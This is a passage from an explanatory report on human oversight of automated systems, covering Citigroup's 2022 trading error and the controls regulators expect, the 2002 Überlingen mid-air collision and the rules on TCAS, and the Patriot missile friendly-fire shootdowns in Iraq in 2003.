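An earlier fault at Citigroup shows what can happen when the people who notice a problem can't stop it themselves. In May 2021 the firm's order router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. A software bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders four months earlier, so Citigroup's monitoring raised no alarm. At 2:27 p.m. the exchange noticed the problem. Citigroup's technology team obtained approval from a trading desk and had cancelled the orders by 2:45. By then the router had sent more than a million orders. If the rate was steady, it sent roughly 650,000 of them after the exchange noticed.

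A broker that lets clients send orders to an exchange through its systems can also stop those orders. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, the broker must run checks separate from the client's, and only the broker may set or change the limits those checks use. The American market access rule that Knight broke (SEC Rule 15c3-5) has similar requirements.

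Exchanges can reject orders, pause trading and, in exceptional cases, cancel trades. They can also cancel a member's outstanding orders if the member asks and cannot do so itself for technical reasons. The exchange operator Euronext can refuse an unusually large order before it enters the market. But on May 2 Citigroup's algorithm divided each order into small slices, so the exchanges could not see the $189 billion behind them. Nasdaq could see the falling prices and identified Citigroup as the largest seller. It tried to telephone Citigroup's registered head of trading, who no longer held the job, and needed several more calls to find anyone who could explain.

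Regulators can order a trading suspension, but they seldom know enough in the first few minutes to use that power well. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that Sweden's regulator was in contact with Nasdaq and had not decided whether to act. British regulators imposed their fines two years after the sale.

### Price bands and trading halts

The main Stockholm index fell as much as 8% in five minutes, and the error briefly cut the value of European shares by about €300 billion. A public holiday in Britain had left European markets with about a quarter less liquidity than usual, according to Bloomberg, so the sales moved prices more than they would have on a normal day. The drop on the Nordic exchanges lasted about seven minutes, so prices had probably recovered before the trader saw the risk screen.

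Finextra's *Citigroup trader triggers European flash crash* reported brief trading suspensions in several markets. Nasdaq Stockholm had "volatility guards" that halted trading in a share when its price moved too far from its last price or that day's opening price, with a different threshold for each share.

Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel any trades. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2022) that a market participant's selling had caused the drop and that the exchange's own systems had worked normally. Investors who sold near the bottom therefore bore their losses, and their buyers kept the gains. Cancelling would have spared the sellers, but it would also have undone purchases made in good faith, and some buyers might already have resold the shares.

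American rules set common thresholds instead of a separate one for each share. A US share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes. If a large company's share has averaged $100, it cannot trade below $95 until the average moves or a pause gives buyers time to return.

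Another rule covers the whole US market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. Falls caused by the pandemic, not by a trading error, triggered the 7% pause on four days in March 2020.

If Sweden had applied the same thresholds to its main index, the 8% fall would have closed the market for 15 minutes, about twice as long as the drop lasted. A pause would have protected some people from selling at bad prices and might have prompted Citigroup to look at its own orders. Prices recovered quickly without one, although nobody could have known at 9:00 a.m. that they would. Euronews (2022) reported that Verena Ross, who chairs ESMA, saw the crash as further evidence that trading halts play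 a central role.

### What blocks and halts cost

Hard blocks and halts also stop people who have made no mistake. During a halt, a fund that needs cash cannot sell and a bank cannot offset a new risk. A block on a single firm's order does less harm but can still be expensive.

In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move its shares from another bank by buying and selling the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The two orders would have cancelled each other out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff saw the rejected purchase, hurriedly split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, without a price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. With no sale to offset it, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7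 million.

The main fault lay in Citigroup's software, which did not check the exchange's limit in advance or show staff that the two orders belonged together. Still, the case shows why a firm cannot simply set every limit very low. Someone has to deal with each blocked order, often against a deadline, and may know less about it than the person who entered it.

The desire to avoid needless stops also explains one of the weak controls on May 2. Citigroup's algorithmic system suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was reasonable at the time, because a 5% limit would have interrupted a lot of legitimate trading, but nobody reviewed the change when markets calmed down. Two years later, the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders,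 worth $2.4 billion, and the PRA found that the old 5% limit would have significantly reduced the sales.

A firm can let a second person check a blocked order and release it. The trader still cannot override the block, but a legitimate order is delayed instead of lost. This works for most trades, though in the 2018 case a short delay was enough to miss the auction.

### What ESMA expects in 2026

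The Citigroup crash led ESMA and national regulators to examine firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls, but standards varied and were not always robust. ESMA followed this with a non-binding briefing in February 2026. The briefing applies in the EU, so it covers Citigroup's German firm but not its London one.

According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading apply if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even when a trader authorises each order before it goes to the exchange. Software that only chooses which exchange receives an order is exempt. The trader's click on a $196 billion confirmation illustrates why a person's approval alone is a poor reason to relax the other controls.

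Under ESMA's definition, a limit is not a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, even with a third party's consent. Traders must not be able to get around the limit by splitting up a blocked order, and any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders had changed the size limit in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

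Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. ESMA suggests that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order's details, and that repeated warnings should alert monitoring staff. On May 2, retyping 58 million in the same wrong box would not have exposed the mistake, but typing the total value in dollars probably would have.

Firms must also apply limits to both parent and child orders. They must check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent, which Knight did not do. But ESMA does not mention limits on a whole basket, and Citigroup's basket consisted of hundreds of parent orders, one for each share. A firm could therefore follow this part of the briefing fully and still lack the block that both British regulators considered most important.

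A firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. Its contracts must let it monitor, suspend or terminate the trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had already applied the same principle in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), which held Citigroup's German firm responsible even though it had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London.

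Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, and the risk function must have the authority to challenge the trader. In ESMA's view, the head of the trading desk is not independent enough, and a technology department lacks the necessary powers. Staff may respond to alerts by cancelling orders, withdrawing from a market or using the kill switch.

The briefing also covers AI. Algorithmic trading is not currently on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed annually, so trading firms' main duties still come from the older trading rules. ESMA observes that some firms use deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, and that conventional algorithms often act on these without human intervention. It wants firms to consider those signals when setting their limits and to be able to explain how AI affects their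 algorithms' decisions. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a major untested change.

### Fines for firms and a duty for executives

The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA started its calculation from the revenue of the desks concerned since May 2013, when Citigroup introduced its basket limit in New York, so the fine in effect covered the years in which the firm had no such limit in London. BaFin fined the German firm €12,975,000, and the Nasdaq exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki imposed fines of 6 million Swedish kronor and €350,000 respectively.

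None of these decisions penalised an individual. The trader typed the wrong number, dismissed the warnings and confirmed the order, and could easily have become a moral crumple zone. Instead, the Helsinki committee said the error could quite easily recur and reasoned that the firm's controls should have prevented it.

Britain can hold executives responsible for such controls. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks and the largest investment firms to get regulators' approval for each senior manager and to set out that person's duties in a written statement. In its 2018 guidance on algorithmic trading, the PRA said it expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for such trading. Below that level, firms must certify each year that the people who approve or monitor their trading algorithms are fit to do so.

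To penalise a senior manager, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in the post could reasonably be expected to take. Knight's chief executive signed a statement about the firm's controls once a year, whereas a British senior manager is responsible for an area continuously, including for software installed the week before.

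The regime also suits a case like Citigroup's because the firm had received many warnings. The PRA had criticised its controls every year from 2018 to 2021, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. That November, internal auditors found that only 61% of the controls they tested in this part of the business were effective. The firm's review in March 2021 led to a list of 59 corrective actions. An executive in charge of algorithmic trading would have found it hard to claim ignorance, but could have replied that the firm was working through the list, had fixed most of the problems and had outside confirmation of some of the repairs. The two British notices do not identify the responsible executive or discuss whether that person had taken reasonable steps.

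## The Überlingen air collision, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both aircraft had a working automatic collision-avoidance system, which issued instructions 36 seconds before the impact that would have kept them apart. The cargo crew followed these instructions, but the passenger crew followed an air traffic controller who had just ordered them to do the opposite. Knight and Citigroup needed a quicker way for people to stop a machine, whereas at Überlingen the machine's instructions were correct and a human order overrode them. After the collision, aviation authorities strengthened the rules requiring pilots to follow the system, even against a controller's order.

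The fullest account of the night is the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. It works independently of ground equipment. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, calls such systems ACAS.

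TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates the distance from the time a reply takes to arrive, and the closing speed from successive distances. It then estimates

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed.

When TCAS issued its instructions at Überlingen, the aircraft were 13.2 km apart and closing at about 365 metres per second, which left about 36 seconds before they collided.

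TCAS issues two levels of alert. A traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. They must not manoeuvre because of it, and *ACAS Bulletin 19* stresses that they must still obey the controller. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. TCAS never advises a turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough.

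The warning times depend on altitude. A booklet by the FAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these thresholds, in seconds before closest approach:

| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 20 | none |
| 1,000–2,350 | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 |

TCAS also checks that the aircraft are close in altitude, or soon will be. Before issuing a resolution advisory, it models a climb and a descent and compares the vertical gap each would produce. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

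The design assumes that a pilot will start to respond within 5 seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS later strengthens the instruction, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to start and must reach 2,500 feet per minute. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent, although it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

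### One controller at two workstations

The collision happened over Germany, but a Swiss company, Skyguide, controlled that airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on duty that night. At about 21:15 UTC (23:15 local time), one of them went to rest in a lounge, as was usual when traffic was light. This left the other responsible for all of Zurich's airspace, with one assistant who was not qualified to control traffic.

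Technicians working on the control room's systems had put the radar into a reduced mode that disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. The controller did not realise this. According to the BFU, the warning would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The technicians also wanted to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. The controller refused at first because he needed them, but agreed a few minutes later when the departing system manager asked again and assured him that a backup was available. The backup then developed a fault.

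Meanwhile, a delayed Airbus was approaching the small airport at Friedrichshafen. To handle it, the controller had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar scales. He tried to phone the airport seven times but could not get through. A second system manager and another controller were in the room to support the technical work, but nobody had explained their roles to him, so he did not ask them for help.

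The cargo aircraft, a Boeing 757, reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later the crew of the passenger aircraft, a Tupolev Tu-154, first called Zurich and reported the same altitude. The two aircraft were still nearly 120 km apart, on paths that crossed at right angles. The controller did not notice the conflict. He had until 21:33:49 to order a normal descent and still keep the required distance between them.

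An alarm alerted controllers in Karlsruhe to the danger at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU thought such a broadcast would only have caused confusion, and nobody knows whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

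### The last 50 seconds

| Time | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | As the order ends, TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
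| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute, so the controller's order to descend seemed to resolve a problem they already knew about. They had received only a traffic advisory when the order came and were right to start descending, but they mistakenly continued after the automated instruction to climb.

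The copilot, who had no official role on this flight, said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller's second order cut the discussion short. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, so the instructor looked for it on the wrong side.

The Boeing's copilot had just left his seat for the lavatory. The captain switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the TCAS instruction and reached the required rate of descent after twelve. He could not report the descent immediately because the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency.

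The controller saw that the Tupolev had begun to descend, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. Even if he had been watching then, there would hardly have been time for him to work out and transmit a new instruction and for a crew to carry it out.

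The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either set of instructions would have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. In simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the first TCAS instructions produced a safe vertical gap when both crews obeyed them accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed below.

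TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in altitude. These two were less than 100 feet apart vertically as they descended, so TCAS never reversed them. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. Eurocontrol found that the change would have triggered a reversal and separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed the new instruction.

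### Which instruction came first

The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. It also described correctly following controllers' orders, along with keeping a lookout, as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and called TCAS an additional instrument. It did not cover a direct conflict between a controller's order and a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority.

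ICAO's documents were inconsistent. Training objectives it circulated in August 1997 advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. But its operating procedures allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. The BFU found this freedom incompatible with the way TCAS works. It listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

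The Tupolev's crew also had little practice with TCAS. They had studied it in a classroom and aboard an aircraft on the ground, but never in a simulator, and the airline said its pilots had not encountered a TCAS alert in service.

On January 31, 2001, two wide-bodied aircraft had nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) identifies two factors common to that incident and Überlingen: controllers gave instructions that conflicted with TCAS, and pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to its advice. Japan's investigators recommended that ICAO strengthen its guidance, but their report is dated July 12, 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

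### The rule that followed

In a letter dated August 30, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), ICAO asked its member states to ensure that national and airline manuals stressed the importance of following TCAS instructions and never manoeuvring against them, "even if ATC [air traffic control] issues conflicting instructions". ICAO then amended its operating procedures for pilots, with effect in 2003. On March 13, 2003, it adopted a requirement that airlines' operations manuals cover the use of TCAS, applicable from November 27 that year.

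Controllers already had a matching rule. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to a resolution advisory, the controller "shall not attempt to modify the aircraft flight path". The rule had no effect at Überlingen because the Tupolev's crew never reported their advisory and the controller did not hear the Boeing's report.

The rules also specify when responsibility passes from the controller. SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference, quotes the ICAO text in its article *ACAS Regulation and Procedures*. When an aircraft leaves its cleared path to comply with TCAS, or a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller "ceases to be responsible for providing separation" between that aircraft and any others directly affected by the manoeuvre. The version in force in 2002 mentioned only the departure from the cleared path. Adding the pilot's report makes the transfer easier for a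 controller to recognise.

The controller becomes responsible again in one of two ways, both of which make clear to each side who is in charge. The crew may report that they have returned to their previous clearance, and the controller acknowledges the report. Or the crew may report that they are returning to it, and the controller acknowledges the report and issues a different clearance, which the crew acknowledges. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same transfer of responsibility.

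The pilot in command remains responsible for the aircraft and keeps some discretion. European airline rules quoted by SKYbrary require pilots to act on a resolution advisory immediately "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". But pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A pilot who receives an advisory to climb may therefore refuse for good reason, but may not descend.

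### Why limit a human veto

The rule takes away the controller's veto for less than a minute. At cruising altitude, the intervention window after a resolution advisory is about 35 seconds. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, and the BFU found that they could not have reported it sooner. If the controller had heard them, he would have had 13 seconds left to understand the situation, choose an instruction and get a pilot to carry it out.

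Pilots are restricted for a different reason. A pilot who overrides an ordinary warning mainly changes the risk to their own aircraft. But when instructions are coordinated, the other crew is already moving on the assumption that the first will follow its own instruction. If the first crew does the opposite, both aircraft may end up at the same altitude. To override safely, a pilot would have to know what the other crew was about to do, and they cannot judge this by eye at night, at a closing speed of about 1,300 km an hour.

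According to ICAO, a crew that does not respond to its TCAS leaves the other aircraft's TCAS with fewer options and makes it less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS.

There are good reasons not to abolish the pilot's discretion. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, and it relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports. A pilot may also know that a climb would stall the aircraft or a descent would take it into a mountain. Warnings about terrain and dangerous wind already take priority over TCAS. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that in a conflict between two aircraft the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

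This argument depends on how reliable the system is and how narrow its task is. TCAS estimates when two aircraft will be closest and gives vertical instructions. Its developers tested it in millions of simulated encounters and in trials on scheduled flights before the United States made it compulsory. A rule that favours the machine needs this kind of evidence, because operators can trust an automatic system too much, as Patriot missile crews did in Iraq in 2003.

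### Who answered for the collision

The BFU's legal task was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. It named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also named the unclear rules and Skyguide's night-shift staffing. For years, managers had knowingly tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

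The controller could easily have become a moral crumple zone. He had overlooked the conflict, given the fatal order and then looked away. But the BFU saw no reason to doubt his general competence, and traced much of his workload to decisions by others. Nobody had assessed the risks of doing the technical work during a night shift, and the written instructions for that work did not explain which functions he would lose. In May 2001 he had allowed two aircraft to come too close to each other, also while working without a second controller. The company held a 30-minute debriefing, kept no record of what was said, and added a distance scale to the radar screens.

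FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU criticized Skyguide most widely, and that Skyguide accepted it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. Its October 2001 safety policy had made managers responsible for the safety performance of their own divisions, so the managers responsible for the staffing practice were identifiable before the accident.

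In February 2004, three months before the BFU published its report, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth employee, and acquitted four others. This fits the tracing condition, under which responsibility can rest on earlier choices. The managers could have put a second controller in the room, even though they could not have prevented the collision in the last minute before it.

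The German state also faced a claim, although the controller worked for a Swiss company. Letters of agreement between the two countries' air navigation services had assigned the daily work of air traffic control to that company. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Tupolev's owner, Bashkirian Airlines, because air traffic control was a duty of the state and Germany had not validly transferred it. The government appealed, and the parties later settled.

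### Compliance, automation and ACAS X

The FAA reports that pilots using an early version of TCAS ignored most initial advisories that would have reversed their vertical direction, such as an instruction to climb during a descent. When pilots did follow these advisories, controllers considered them disruptive. Engineers changed the next version so that, in some of these encounters, it first advises pilots to limit their vertical speed and strengthens the instruction only if necessary.

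The wording of the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" also caused problems. It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster, which brought the aircraft closer together. Version 7.1, whose specification appeared in 2008, replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off". The new version also made TCAS better at reversing its instructions when two aircraft climb or descend together, as they had at Überlingen. ICAO required all units to meet this standard from January 2017, more than 14 years after the collision.

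Airbus has gone further with an autopilot mode that flies the resolution advisory, first certified on the A380 in 2009. Ordinary TCAS keeps the pilot in the loop, because the aircraft does not respond until the pilot acts, whereas the Airbus mode puts the pilot on the loop, able to disconnect the autopilot. A distracted crew therefore no longer leaves the aircraft on a collision course, and the 5 seconds that TCAS allows for the pilot to react matter less.

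ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, gives the same kinds of instruction. TCAS chooses them using rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas for ACAS X engineers used a computer to work out in advance which advisory best balances avoiding collisions with avoiding needless alarms, across a very large number of possible encounters. Standards bodies published a specification for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. In July 2026, SKYbrary still listed TCAS version 7.1 as the required standard.

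## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing all three people on board. In both cases the system reported an incoming enemy missile, and the soldiers who could have prevented the engagement believed it, whereas one crew at Überlingen had disobeyed a correct automatic instruction. The Patriot crews had too little time to discover the error, and the Army had trained them not to doubt such reports.

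### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station. It reports to a battalion command centre, where a tactical director and an assistant coordinate several batteries. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, each track counts as unknown, friendly or hostile, and the battery may fire at a hostile one.

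The computer compares a track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for different threats. One such threat is a tactical ballistic missile, such as a Scud, which follows a high arc to a target on the ground. Another is an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so for a Patriot crew it is a direct attack on their own battery.

One of the characteristics is whether the object answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. An enemy missile does not reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

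### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode (human in the loop), but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). In both modes, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can more easily mistake one object for another, and in the 1980s the Army initially told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for people to do step by step.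 The Army came out of the war confident in the mode and kept using it.

Hawley mainly criticizes the mode for being nearly all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

In 2003, three parties could stop a Patriot battery from firing: the Air Force, which had overall control of engagements; the battalion, which could keep the battery's launchers on standby; and the battery's own crew, who could decline to shoot. But the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence without asking for permission.

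### The British Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time. The British Ministry of Defence announced in *Operations in Iraq* (2003) that its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest public account of their deaths is the ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the air force's inquiry.

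A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on the screen, coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They fired, as the rules allowed, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft began its descent.

The ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. Neither explains how the time was measured, and the shorter figure may cover only the last stage. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but to the crew, waiting meant doing nothing as what appeared to be a missile approached.

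The inquiry listed several contributory factors:

- **Classification.** The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder passed a check before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. A procedure existed for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew did not know that theirs had failed. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
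- **Links.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, so checking a track with anyone else was slow and they could not see the wider air picture. With a better picture, the inquiry considered, they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft.
- **Training and rules.** The crew had trained on generic threats and hardly at all on false alarms. The rules of engagement did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified, and the planners of the return route had not taken the batteries' positions into account.

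The missing codes are the hardest of these factors to weigh. The inquiry concluded only that the lack of codes made the accident more likely, and if the transponder had lost all power, it might not have answered the simpler query either. The broad criteria seem more important, because they affected every friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder that came in to land over a battery.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

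### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This in effect put a person back in the loop, but the safeguard depended on everyone remembering that, with the battery still in automatic mode, making a launcher ready was the same as firing it.

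On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier from a mission. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

Near Karbala, a battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command centre, which marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for itself and the troops it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

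The second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, since two neighbouring batteries could agree because they shared a fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", the paths of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Ghanem's warning that a checking program can miss the same errors as the program it checks also applies to radars. A different kind of sensor, or someone with the flight plans, would have provided better confirmation.

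The tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the launchers, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to White's aircraft.

The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch. But according to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". This wording fits Hawley's account of a misunderstood order.

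### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary, published an unclassified summary of its review in January 2005. It judged that Patriot had done its main job well. Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they protected, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight certain successes and one probable success.

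It also gave figures that explain how a system with such a good record could be so dangerous to its own side. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. Enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights that even a tiny error rate per flight made errors a large share of engagements. Halving the number of errors would still have left one engagement in ten against a friendly aircraft.

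*Machine Failing* gives a higher proportion, three incidents in 12 engagements, because it includes an episode between the two shootdowns in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended fixing the IFF system, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

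### Why the crews deferred to the system

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was troubled by what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the accident files, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

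They concluded that the operators had mostly done what the Army had taught them. Patriot's culture stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of set drills, which crews could perform well without learning to recognise a doubtful track. The Army's board of inquiry judged the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key control positions.

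Years earlier, Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, paying little attention to whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem, and the test results did not reach the training courses. Hawley therefore warned against blaming the crews too much.

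Hawley had opposed using the automatic mode against aircraft since before Patriot entered service, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning of this kind of failure, so he was not a neutral observer. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently found that crews had learned to trust the system, which makes his explanation more credible.

Better crews might not have prevented the shootdowns. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. It puts more weight on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software. They asked for users' feedback only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. The Tornado case partly supports both views. A crew trained on false alarms might have waited, but only if it had reason to suspect one, and the broken transponder and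 poor radio links had removed the best reasons for suspicion.

The Army afterwards added checks to Patriot's chain of command for firing, and it now teaches operators how to query a classification. But when it tested new software in 2006, the conditions that lead to such shootdowns were still far too common. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training remained too short and that similar incidents still occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is in.

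### Who was held responsible

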